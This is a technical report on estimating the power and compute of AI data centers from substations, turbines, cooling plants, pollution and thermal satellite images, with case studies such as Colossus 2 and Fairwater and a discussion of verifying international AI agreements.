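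This site had turbines running before its first new substation was connected. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100e to September 2024, with 139 MW of IT power, close to the 145 MW in the H100 version of the running example. The new substation was still not quite connected in March 2025. If the old substation supplied no more than 50 MW until then, turbines must have carried most of the load whenever the cluster ran at full power. An estimate based only on the site's substations that winter would therefore have missed most of its capacity.

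The number of turbines is a poor guide to power unless the analyst can identify the model. Regulators have approved 41 permanent turbines of 16.5, 35 and 50 MW at Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI generates power for its larger Colossus 2 site. The 100 MW GB200 version of the running example would need seven of the smallest turbines but only two of the largest, not counting spares.

Counts also go out of date quickly. Groups that sued xAI in April 2026 believed there were 33 temporary turbines at Southaven, and the state regulator then confirmed 46. Cleanview counted 59, with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW, in images from mid-May.

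A substation near a data center may not be supplying its power. Colossus 2 has a very large one just to its west, according to MLGW, but Cleanview reports that the data center took no power from the grid in May 2026. Its electricity came by medium-voltage line from the site of an old power plant in Southaven, across the state border.

Comparing a site's power supply with its hardware can reveal inconsistent figures. Cleanview puts about 550,000 GB200 and GB300 GPUs at Colossus 2. At 2.09 kW each, the figure for the GB200, they would need 1.15 GW of IT power, or about 1.4 GW for the whole site at a peak PUE of 1.2. That is slightly more than the turbines could generate with all of them running. Some of the GPUs were probably not yet running, or they ran below maximum power.

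Batteries are harder still to interpret. Cleanview lists 119 Tesla battery units at Colossus 1 with a capacity of about 120 MW, but its timeline lists 168 units at the same site with 324 MW in 2025, which is almost twice the power per unit. Batteries only store energy, so an analyst shouldn't add their capacity to the site's continuous supply.

Other large sites combine grid power with gas. Abilene has a grid connection and large gas generators on site, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. Adding such a site's grid and turbine capacity gives an upper limit on its load. The actual load may be much lower if the turbines serve mainly as a backup.

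### Backup generators

Backup generators usually run on diesel, and in the United States their exhaust requires an air quality permit. The permit lists the generators' number and capacity, so they are among the best-documented parts of a site. Owners often size them for the facility's peak power, according to Epoch AI.

Assuming an illustrative size of 2.5 MW per generator, a site needs four generators for every 10 MW of facility power, plus any spares. The GB200 version of the running example would need 40 generators at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 47 at 1.4.

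Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta has no generators for its GPUs. Training can tolerate power cuts better than most work because a run can restart from its last saved state, so an owner might back up only the storage, the network and some of the cooling. The generator count at a large AI site therefore gives only a rough minimum for facility power, and a site with few generators isn't necessarily small.

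### What 800-volt distribution changes

Moving to 800-volt direct current (DC) mainly affects the equipment between the medium-voltage supply and the racks. NVIDIA describes a design that converts 13.8 kV alternating current (AC) straight to 800 V DC at the edge of the data center, which removes several conversion steps. A conductor of the same size carries 85% more power than it would with 415 V AC distribution, and the system needs 45% less copper.

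Nvidia plans to move to 800 V DC in stages, according to *NVIDIA outlines 800 VDC power plan for AI factories* (Tarre, 2026). The first product, due in the second half of 2026, is a power rack that stands in the row with the computers and converts the existing AC supply to 800 V DC, so the building's electrical system stays as it is. A power center that supplies a whole row with up to 2 MW should follow in 2027. That is enough for eight Rubin racks at 230 kW each, compared with five in a Fairwater row.

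For new buildings, Nvidia plans a larger unit that supplies a whole data hall. *800 VDC Architecture*, an Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, treats direct conversion from medium voltage as the next generation of this option. Each block is 4.8 MW, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture from Concept to Production*, so the Rubin version of the running example would need eight or nine. The same article mentions a target of 330 kW per rack for the generation that includes Vera Rubin. This is well above the 190–230 kW reported for the rack itself and presumably leaves room for later hardware.

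The new design changes very little outdoors. The substation still has to bring the grid's voltage down to about 13.8 kV for the new equipment, and the heat rejection plant still has to remove the heat. The main gain is in efficiency. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* says more of the available power will reach the chips. In the GB200 version of the running example, a UPS with 95% efficiency wastes about 4 MW. Even if the new design eliminated that loss, a 100 MW substation load would fall by only about 4%, plus a little for cooling. Savings inside the racks could add a few percent more.

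Any visible difference will be next to the building. If owners put the new converters outside the wall, the converters may replace some of the medium-voltage transformers there, and an observer would see different boxes in roughly the same place.

### Why most of the campus is not building

Epoch AI measured three campuses by tracing the edges of the cleared land in free satellite images, then checked the results against blueprints and published reports. The measured areas include substations next to the site but not power plants further away.

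| Campus | Whole site | Main buildings | Buildings' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 0.39 km² | 0.073 km² | 19% |
| Stargate Abilene | 3.5 km² | 0.36 km² | 10% |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 11 km² | Not yet known | – |

Hyperion is the largest data center planned in the United States. Epoch AI's measurement of its area is less than a fifth of Manhattan's, which is about 59 km², although the Federation of American Scientists repeats a popular comparison between the two.

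Campus area is a poor guide to power. Colossus 1 has about 1,150 m² of land per megawatt of IT power, while Abilene will have about 4,250 m² when it is complete. xAI moved into an old Electrolux factory in an industrial park, with neighbors and existing utilities, whereas the developers at Abilene started with open land.

The equipment takes up little of Abilene's 3.5 km². At Edsall's 115 m² per megawatt, a substation for all eight buildings would cover about 0.14 km². A cooling plant with the same ground area per megawatt of IT power as Fairwater's would add about 0.07 km². Together with the buildings, this comes to 16% of the campus. Gas turbines, generators, roads, parking and construction storage yards take up some of the rest, and much of it is open ground.

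Utilities' requirements increase the amount of land needed. ComEd wants a 345 kV yard to have room to grow to almost twice its initial size, with access for new lines from at least two sides. Stormwater ponds or basins take up more land. At Edsall, the new lines need a strip 100 feet wide and 0.9 miles long, or about 44,000 m². That is more than twice the area of the substation, although most of the strip lies outside the data center's campus.

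Owners also have little reason to economize on land. Epoch AI assumes a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which puts Abilene at about $31 billion. At an illustrative $100,000 per acre, the site's 875 acres would cost $88 million, less than 0.3% of the total. A delay caused by a lack of room for another substation or row of chillers would cost far more.

Denser racks therefore make almost no difference to the size of the campus. The data halls at Abilene probably cover about 53,000 m² in total, or 1.5% of the site. Racks five times as dense would free 1.2% of the site.

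### The running example as a whole site

The power figures for the running example agree reasonably well with Epoch AI's estimates for real sites. Epoch's March 2026 figures for Abilene work out at 827 W per H100e, compared with 830 W for the GB200 version of the example. This checks consistency more than it provides independent evidence, because both calculations use the same chip specifications and overheads.

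For the next generation, Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects 1,481,000 H100e on 672 MW at a neighboring site in late 2027. That is 454 W per H100e, somewhat above the 340–410 W calculated for Rubin, and would put the running example at 45 MW. Multiplying Rubin's maximum of 2,300 W per GPU by Epoch AI's general factor of 1.74 gives almost the same result as the projection, so the gap between the two estimates per H100e probably comes from applying a factor derived from the GB200 to a newer rack.

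The table below assumes a peak PUE of 1.2, dry cooling with fans like Fairwater's, open-air substations with Edsall's ratio of area to load, and full backup with 2.5 MW generators. At a peak PUE of 1.4, facility power and yard area would be a sixth larger, and the site would need about a sixth more generators.

| Part of the site | H100 | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Reduction, H100 to Rubin |
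|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU racks | 3,125 | 550 | 157 | 20-fold |
| Data hall | 20,000 m² | 5,300 m² | 1,800–2,100 m² | about 10-fold |
| Building | 74,000 m² | 36,000 m² | 14,000–17,000 m² | 4- to 5-fold |
| IT power | 145 MW | 83 MW | 34–41 MW | about 4-fold |
| Facility power | 174 MW | 100 MW | 41–49 MW | about 4-fold |
| Cooling plant, 6.1 m dry fans | 68 | 39 | 16–19 | about 4-fold |
| Backup generators | 70 | 40 | 17–20 | about 4-fold |
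| Substation yard | 20,000 m² | 11,500 m² | 4,700–5,700 m² | up to 4-fold |
| 84 MVA transformers, with one spare | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2-fold |

The substation yard would probably shrink by less than the table suggests. Even a small load needs a spare transformer, breakers and space for the incoming lines. ComEd's smallest plot for a 138 kV yard is more than twice the yard area estimated for the Rubin cluster.

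But a cluster that small might not need a new substation. Its 41–49 MW is less than the 50 MW that MLGW planned to get from an existing Memphis substation for $760,000.

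## Identifying and measuring a known site

An analyst who knows where a site is can also use the ratios between compute, power and outdoor plant in reverse, counting the cooling units to estimate the site's power and then its compute. The first limit on this method is image resolution.

### What each resolution shows

The table combines advice from the Federation of American Scientists and Epoch AI on which parts of a site are visible at each resolution.

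| Image resolution | Usual source | Visible parts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, a free European satellite service | Cleared land, new roads, buildings, finished roofs |
| 50 cm | Commercial satellites | Substation equipment, generators, cooling units, large fans |
| 30 cm or finer | The sharpest commercial satellites, aircraft | Small fans on each chiller |

A Sentinel-2 pixel covers 100 m², so one of the buildings at Abilene fills about 450 pixels, enough to tell roughly when the roof went on. A cooling tower fan 5.5 m across is half a pixel wide and doesn't show up, but in 50 cm imagery it is 11 pixels wide. The fans on an air-cooled chiller are usually a little under 1 m across, which is less than two pixels at 50 cm and about three at 30 cm.

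Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation, and a recent sharp image can cost several thousand dollars in total. Google Earth offers sharp images for free, but they are often old, and users can't choose the date. On a small budget, it makes sense to watch a site with Sentinel-2, which takes new images often, and buy a sharp image when something changes. Clouds block the view of both kinds of satellite, which can leave long gaps between usable images in rainy regions.

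### Data center or warehouse

Data centers and warehouses can both be very large buildings with flat, pale roofs, so the Federation distinguishes them by what is around them. A building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas, with no cooling or power equipment, is probably a warehouse. Colossus 1 is in a former factory, and the Federation notes that its main building might not be recognizable as a data center without the equipment around it.

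Telling an AI data center from an ordinary one is much harder. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of verification methods, satellite images are unlikely to show the difference. The amount of cooling equipment is a clue, since Fairwater's GPU building has almost five times as much power per square meter of roof as the storage building beside it. But a large enough building of ordinary computers needs as much cooling as a smaller AI cluster. At a known site, company statements and permits usually show which kind it is.

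### Construction at Ajman

Images show the progress of construction better than they show what a finished data center is doing. The Federation lists the stages to look for: clearing the land, laying out the hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling plant and substation, and commissioning. It compared images of Khazna's 100 MW site in Ajman with the company's announcements.

| Khazna's announcement | Evidence from images |
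|---|---|
| October 15, 2024: work has started | October 14, 2024: the outline of the site and the beginnings of a road |
| October 2024: in operation by the third quarter of 2025 | August 22, 2025: steel frame still going up |
| April 21, 2025: "steel structures" complete | April 3, 2025: foundations unfinished |
| April 2025: first phase complete in December 2026 | November 13, 2025: roof well advanced |

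The first announcement was accurate, and a free 10 m image was enough to confirm it. The claim about the steel was apparently false. Images from May and June show the builders still laying what look like concrete slabs, and in August part of the foundation still had no steel on it. The April 3 image alone would not prove the claim false, because it was taken 18 days before the announcement. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation acknowledges.

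The revised date of December 2026 is 26 months after work started, within the 18–30 months that the Federation gives as normal for a data center. The original schedule allowed less than a year. Someone who knew the normal range could have doubted that schedule without any images, but the images showed how far behind the project was.

The Federation also found earlier signs of work. An image from May 2024, five months before the company's announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. They would have meant little to someone who didn't already know Khazna's plans for the site.

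### Estimating power from the cooling plant

Once the cooling plant is in place, Epoch AI uses it to estimate the site's power. The steps are:

1. Identify the type of cooling unit.
2. Count the units and, depending on the type, count or measure their fans.
3. Estimate the capacity of one unit.
4. Calculate the power of the site.

For the third step, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models that predict a unit's cooling capacity from its visible features. For air-cooled chillers, the model uses the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's ground area. This works because the fans limit how much air a unit can move, and therefore how much heat it can remove.

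The last step uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the plant also removes from power supplies and lighting. It must be above 1 but below the peak PUE, because facility power includes the electricity that runs the outdoor cooling equipment, and the heat from that electricity isn't part of what the equipment removes from the building.

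Colossus 2, xAI's larger site in Memphis, provides an example. In an image from September 8, 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers and estimated that they could support 200 MW, or 1.65 MW each, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Treating the 200 MW as cooling capacity and assuming a cooling overhead of 1.1:

IT power = 1.65 MW × 121 / 1.1 = 182 MW

At a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would draw 255 MW.

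The estimate can be checked against a later filing by SpaceX, which has since merged with xAI. The filing describes the first cluster at the site as about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the GPU servers alone. Adding 14% for network and storage gives 239 MW of IT power, so the estimate of 182 MW is 24% too low. If Epoch AI's 200 MW already refers to IT power, then that figure is 16% too low. xAI may also have added chillers after the image was taken but before October, when Epoch AI believes the cluster started up.

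The research firm SemiAnalysis also put the cooling capacity at about 200 MW, according to The Decoder's *SemiAnalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. Like Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis uses satellite images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the filing. Bontigui and Patel of SemiAnalysis list dry coolers and adiabatic units at the site, while Epoch AI lists chillers and air-cooled condensers. The difference matters little here because SemiAnalysis's figures work out to 1.5 MW per unit, close to Epoch AI's 1.65 MW.

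### How accurate the model is

Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity of two sites, and its model's estimates for both were almost exactly right. For other sites, it had to compare the model's estimates with less direct evidence, such as the power calculated from a known number of chips. Those estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values.

These results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before the adjustment. According to the product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment, and a satellite image doesn't show fan speed or water temperature.

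Overall, according to Epoch AI, 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, there is an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW. Its database covers 96 data centers, so about 19 of the estimates would be off by more than a factor of 1.4. If a treaty set a limit of 100 MW, an estimate of 120 MW would be a good reason to ask for an inspection but wouldn't prove a violation.

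A correct estimate of cooling capacity can also lead to a wrong estimate of IT power. The cooling towers at Google's Omaha building appear to have 2.7 times the capacity its computers need. For Colossus 1, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, the Federation reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW.

Epoch AI prefers to base its estimates on the number and type of chips where it can. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* describes these estimates as more reliable than those based on cooling equipment, but harder to obtain. The number of chips has to come from a company or someone with inside knowledge.

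### The wrong type of cooler at Fairwater

The factor of 1.4 applies only if the analyst has identified the cooling equipment correctly. The rejected estimate of 1.5 GW for Fairwater Wisconsin, which was calculated as if dry fans were cooling towers, is about four times Epoch AI's current figure of 369 MW.

The site has 172 fans, so 1.5 GW is 8.7 MW per fan and 369 MW is 2.1 MW per fan. Most of the difference comes from the extra heat that evaporation removes. A cooling tower usually gives off a visible plume of vapor on a cold day and a dry cooler doesn't, so a winter image may help to tell them apart, and water permits can also help.

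The building's size showed that the 1.5 GW estimate was wrong, but a figure from MISO, the regional grid operator, could easily have seemed to confirm it. MISO was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in the same village in 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on the site. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings together will have 737 MW of IT power, or 884 MW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.2. MISO's figure was probably a plan for the wider campus, and its similarity to the mistaken estimate looks like a coincidence.

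### Amazon's buildings

The cooling model doesn't cover standard Amazon data centers, because they cool the servers directly with air and have no separate cooling plant outdoors. It therefore can't be used to check Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which has 1,037 MW of IT power and is now the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks.

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on other evidence, including an October 2025 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That count is consistent with the seven buildings Epoch AI already considered operational, which it estimates at 398 MW in total, or about 57 MW each. It assigns about the same power to each of the next nine buildings.

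Epoch AI estimates when a building starts operating by looking at its roof, rooftop chimneys and backup generators. Its rule of thumb is that a building is operational five months after the roof is complete. For buildings 17 and 18, it added another four months because the equipment around them was unfinished in June 2026, and estimated that they would start operating on October 19.

New Carlisle's first-place ranking depends on that date. Without the last two buildings, the site would have 910 MW, less than the 946 MW at Colossus 2. If Amazon needed a few more months than Epoch AI assumed, New Carlisle was still in second place in November 2026.

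### Colossus 2 and the claimed gigawatt

In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running, and xAI advertised it as the first AI data center to use a gigawatt. Epoch AI replied that the site didn't have enough cooling to run its 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter, when cooling equipment can remove more heat. The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the site's cooling capacity at 350 MW.

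The model's usual error is far too small to explain the gap. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of two, the site would have had only 700 MW of cooling. At the GB200's 2.09 kW per GPU, 350 MW would be enough for about 167,000 GPUs, less than a third of the number claimed.

Epoch AI has since published a timeline of the site, which suggests that even 350 MW was more than the computers were using. It puts the IT power in operation on January 13 at 239 MW, the same as in October. The extra cooling was for a second cluster that hadn't started yet.

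| Date | IT power, Epoch AI's estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | First cluster in the SpaceX filing; 121 chillers |
| January 2026 | 239 MW | One array of large dry fans almost complete, two more apparently under construction |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | Second cluster in the filing; first array in operation |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | Expansion described in the filing; cooling for about 850 MW, gas turbines for about 900 MW |

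These estimates take the megawatts from the company's filing and use the images to check whether the equipment needed for each stage was there. For June, Epoch AI added up the server power of all three stages, at least 830 MW, and multiplied it by 1.14. The estimate from the cooling count was 10% lower than this total, and the turbine estimate was 5% lower. The estimates agree well, but the filing described the last stage as the next phase of expansion, so Epoch AI inferred from the equipment that xAI had completed it.

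Whether Colossus 2 has reached a gigawatt depends on whether one counts IT power or facility power. Its IT power had not reached a gigawatt as of November 2026, when Epoch AI's estimate was still 946 MW. The June figure corresponds to facility power of 1.1 GW at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 1.3 GW at 1.4, while the April figure corresponds to less than 0.7 GW. The site therefore passed a gigawatt of facility power between April and June. Epoch AI had forecast in November 2025 that this would happen in February 2026, and in January it changed the forecast to May.

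The number of GPUs is less certain than the power. Epoch AI's estimate of 1,112,000 H100e corresponds to about 440,000 GPUs, and Cleanview gave 550,000. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) cites roughly 770,000 GPUs on nearly 1 GW of computing power. That is 1.3 kW per GPU, well below the 1.83 kW that each GPU in a GB200 rack draws. The 770,000 may include GPUs that weren't yet running.

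Epoch AI expects the site to have 1,531 MW of IT power by February 2027 but fixed cooling for only about 1,390 MW, with mobile coolers making up the difference. Mobile coolers can be moved in or out between two images, which is another reason to treat a cooling count as approximate.

### Pollution as evidence of operation

A count of coolers or turbines shows how much power a site could use. To find out whether the site is running, an analyst needs a signal that changes with the load. At Colossus 2, one such signal is air pollution, because gas turbines across the state border in Southaven supply the power.

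Gauld and colleagues measured the turbines' nitrogen oxides with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes North America every hour. Each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km, so a single image shows very little. The researchers combined two weeks of images at a time, rotating each one so that the wind always blew in the same direction and the plumes lined up. They then subtracted the average pollution from before the plant existed. To convert the result into emissions, they calibrated the method on seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys, where the uncorrected estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78.

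A plume was first detected in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg per hour. Emissions averaged 870 kg per hour after February 2026 and were about 1,250 kg per hour in August. This increase supports Epoch AI's view that the site grew substantially during 2026. Emissions rose later than turbine capacity, which suggests that many turbines stood idle at first.

The emissions can't be converted directly into megawatts. Most of the turbines had no catalysts to remove nitrogen oxides, and a turbine with a catalyst emits far less for the same power. If all the turbines had met the limits in the permit for the permanent plant, they would have emitted about 47 kg per hour, which is too little for this method to detect. The method also wouldn't work for a data center that runs on grid power.

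### Thermal images

Every data center gives off heat, whatever its power source, so thermal cameras could show whether a site is running. Until recently, no commercial satellite could do this in enough detail. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-1 in 2023 with a resolution of 3.5 m, but its camera failed. HotSat-2, which has the same resolution, launched on March 30, 2026. It started commercial operations in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026), and the World Meteorological Organization's record *HOTSAT-2* lists it as operational.

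At 3.5 m resolution, one of Fairwater's large fans is less than two pixels wide and the small fans on a chiller are invisible. A warm row of coolers should still stand out from its surroundings. If half the rows at a new site are warm and the others are as cool as the ground, the owner has probably started only part of the plant. Warm transformers would show that a substation is carrying power, which an ordinary image can't show.

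SatVu sells thermal imaging to investors as a way to learn when a data center starts up, and its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims this is often possible days or weeks before a public announcement. The company gives no error rate, and its example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. HotSat-1 took the picture before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. The picture shows that a large computing site is visible in infrared, but bitcoin mines also run around the clock, so heat alone doesn't distinguish them from AI clusters.

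The first pictures from HotSat-2 show two refineries and a gas plant, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026). The satellite photographed one of the refineries, in Cuba, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. A refinery is an easier target than a data center because parts of it are hundreds of degrees hotter than a data center's coolers. HotSat-2's mid-wave infrared sensors are most sensitive to hot objects, and a surface at 50 °C gives off most of its radiation at longer wavelengths.

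Clouds block infrared light and one satellite can't watch a site continuously, although SatVu also advertises monitoring around the clock, regardless of weather. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips run constantly. HotSat-2 can't check this alone because it passes over any given place only around noon and midnight. SatVu plans to eventually have enough satellites to pass over a site 20 times a day.

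Thermal images are easier to interpret when taken at night, because the sun can heat an ordinary warehouse roof above the temperature of a data center's coolant. Roofs are a poor guide at liquid-cooled sites because the coolant carries most of the heat out through pipes, so a well-insulated roof may look cool even when the hall is at full load. Thermal images may be more useful for Amazon's buildings, where the heat leaves as warm air through the building itself and there are no outdoor coolers to count.

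Turning a thermal image into megawatts is harder still. The heat a cooler removes depends on both its airflow and its temperature, but the image shows only its surface temperature. Fans often speed up as the load rises to keep the water temperature steady, so a plant at full load can look much like one at half load. A drone gets close enough to show individual pipes and coils, as SynMax's did over Fairwater, but SynMax's power estimate for the site is still far below the others.

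### From power to compute

Even a perfect measurement of a site's power would not identify the type of chip. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for several sites. The last row covers the nine buildings Microsoft is adding at Fairwater Wisconsin.

| Site | Accelerators | IT power | Compute | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Trainium2 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
| Colossus 1 | Mostly H100 and H200 | 340 MW | 276,000 H100e | 810 |
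| Colossus 2 | B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,180 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, 2026 | B200 | 369 MW | 446,000 H100e | 1,210 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, buildings planned for 2028 | Later generations | 1,526 MW | 3,639,000 H100e | 2,380 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third-highest compute, behind Colossus 2 and Abilene. The new buildings at Fairwater should get twice as much compute from each megawatt as the existing one. If Microsoft cools them the same way, the same number of fans would correspond to twice as much compute.

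For a Google site that opened in early 2026, Epoch AI assumes a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs. Inferring the chips from the owner and the opening date is reasonable when the building is new and the owner's purchases are well known. It works less well when a developer rents space to several customers, or when the building is older, because the owner can replace the chips without changing anything outdoors.

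Knowing the hardware at Fairwater Wisconsin greatly narrows the estimate of its computing capacity. The site's estimated power is 369 MW, and with the usual uncertainty factor of 1.4, the actual figure could be anywhere from 264 to 517 MW. If the chips are B200s, as Epoch AI believes, the building holds between 320,000 and 620,000 H100e. If they could be anything from H100s to Rubin GPUs, the range is 180,000 to 1.5 million.

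## Finding a site nobody has announced

Finding an unannounced data center requires different evidence from estimating the power of a known one. A power estimate for a known site can be off by a factor of 1.4 and still be useful. An analyst looking for an unannounced site first has to distinguish it from all the other large buildings in a country.

### How researchers find sites now

Epoch AI starts with text: company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other databases and its own earlier work. It then uses images to pin down the location and confirm what is there.

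The New York Times reported that some of Amazon's Mississippi data centers were in Madison County. Epoch AI's researchers then looked through Google Earth images of a large part of the county, noticed freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched Amazon's site in Indiana. They recognized the company's standard building design, in which the cooling equipment isn't visible. When Epoch AI can't find a site in images, it uses AI tools to search for documents and often finds the address in a permit.

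Other finds are accidental. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

The newspaper report narrowed the search in Mississippi to a single county. Commercial providers charge $15 per square kilometer at the low end for sharp images, so photographing the whole contiguous United States once, about 8 million km², would cost at least $120 million. A searcher can't save money by checking only around large cities, because distance from users matters little. Epoch AI explains that a model takes far longer to process a request than the data takes to travel.

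The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, since even very large ones can look too generic. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* presents Epoch AI's work as such a hunt, but the two sites it describes, Prometheus and Colossus 2, were already publicly known. In the same article, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says the group focuses on cooling because it is a good clue to a site's power. Cooling equipment is therefore useful for estimating how much power a known site uses, but his explanation doesn't show that it leads researchers to unknown sites.

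### Epoch AI's coverage

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. The database therefore probably lacks between 21% and 70% of that capacity.

Epoch AI's own rules exclude much of the missing share, so it is not a measure of capacity that nobody can detect. With some exceptions, the database leaves out sites that opened before 2024. It also leaves out sites planned for less than roughly 100 MW of IT power, though the threshold is lower outside the United States.

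Coverage also depends on how much work the researchers have done. According to Epoch AI, the database had 13 sites in November 2025, all in the United States, with about 15% of global capacity. The share has since tripled, as new sites opened and Epoch AI extended its search to other countries.

Ownership records suggest the same. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, cites an Epoch AI count that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has traced 46% of capacity to a site. The two figures come from different months, but if they are roughly comparable, known companies own more than half of the capacity it hasn't traced to a site.

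Many of the sites in the database had already appeared in news reports, permits or company statements, so the 46% does not show that satellite images alone can find half of all data centers. To measure what imagery can find by itself, someone would have to search a region without these leads and compare the results with a complete list of its data centers.

### How much smaller the target gets

The same computing now fits in a smaller building, which could make a site harder to find, but this is mostly because chips are more efficient, not because racks are denser. In the running example, the building for 100,000 H100e shrinks from 74,000 m² with H100s to 14,000–17,000 m² with Rubin racks. If the racks were as dense as in the Rubin cluster but the chips needed as much power per H100e as the H100, the building would still cover about 61,000 m². Density alone therefore makes it about 17% smaller.

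Denser racks should make the cooling and power equipment stand out more, because the building shrinks while the heat remains, but this effect is also small. IT power per square meter of building rises by a fifth, from 2.0 kW with H100s to 2.3 kW with GB200s and 2.4 kW with Rubin racks. Most of the building holds electrical and cooling equipment, so its size is roughly proportional to that of the equipment outside.

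The reply is stronger if it compares the cluster with other kinds of buildings. An air-conditioned office needs on the order of 0.1 kW of cooling per square meter, and all three versions of the cluster would need about 20 times that.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite US survey data in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The H100 and GB200 buildings are in the larger group, but the Rubin building is in the smaller one, so a cooling tower next to it would be unusual for a commercial building. The survey doesn't cover factories, which often have cooling towers too.

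Epoch AI also expects designs without visible outdoor cooling to become less viable as racks get denser. Fully liquid-cooled racks like Rubin's fit this prediction because they need outdoor equipment to cool the liquid. But New Carlisle, the largest AI data center by power, uses Amazon's standard design, which lacks visible outdoor cooling, so the prediction has not yet come true for the largest sites. A campus with more than a gigawatt of computers would still be hard to overlook for other reasons.

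### Reuse of ordinary industrial buildings

A company that moves into an existing building doesn't need to clear land, lay foundations or put up a roof. These are the stages that free 10 m images show best, and Epoch AI noticed the Amazon site in Mississippi from them. Colossus 1, built in a former Electrolux factory, would have shown few of them.

The equipment added outside the factory was conspicuous and included cooling towers, chillers, two substations and up to 35 gas turbines. Reusing a building therefore still leaves evidence, but seeing it takes sharper, more expensive images than the free ones. A searcher who could afford sharp images only for places with new construction would have had no reason to buy one of this factory.

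The local utility published a satellite image of Colossus 1 with the substations marked in July 2024, about two months before the site reached 100,000 H100e. The case therefore doesn't show whether a searcher would have found the site without that help.

With more efficient hardware, more existing buildings are large enough to hold a given cluster. The H100 version of the running example would need about as much space as the whole Memphis factory, while the Rubin version would need a fifth to a quarter of that space. An existing substation may also be able to power the Rubin version, which would leave one less new structure to notice.

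The cluster would still need a new cooling plant, with 12–14 large chillers or 16–19 fans of the size used at Fairwater. A verifier with older images of an industrial district can look for otherwise unchanged buildings that have gained more cooling than their former use would require. This takes sharp images from at least two dates, and someone must check each building with new equipment, since factories and cold stores also buy chillers.

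### Sites under 100 MW

Epoch AI warns that data centers under 100 MW are harder to find and could together account for a significant amount of power. In the United States, the H100 version of the running example (145 MW of IT power) would qualify for Epoch AI's database, but the GB200 version (83 MW) and the Rubin version (34–41 MW) would qualify only if the site was due to grow.

Even so, Epoch AI tracks at least two sites of about this size. Its *CoreWeave Chester VA* page lists one in Virginia at 88,000 H100e and 82 MW, very close to the GB200 version. Epoch AI judged from colored streaks on the cooling tower fans that the site's second building was running. The streaks appear because many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, and the blades of a turning fan move in between.

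A site in North Carolina has the equivalent of 43,000 H100s on 36 MW, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC*. Images show the data hall and a yard of utility equipment, but the 36 MW figure comes from a public disclosure.

These cases show that someone who already has a location can recognize a cluster the size of the running example. Finding one without a location is harder because so many other sites look similar. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which the original source describes as likely too low. They also cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A search for an undeclared 40 MW cluster would turn up hundreds of legitimate sites, so the verifier would need a good list of declared sites to rule out.

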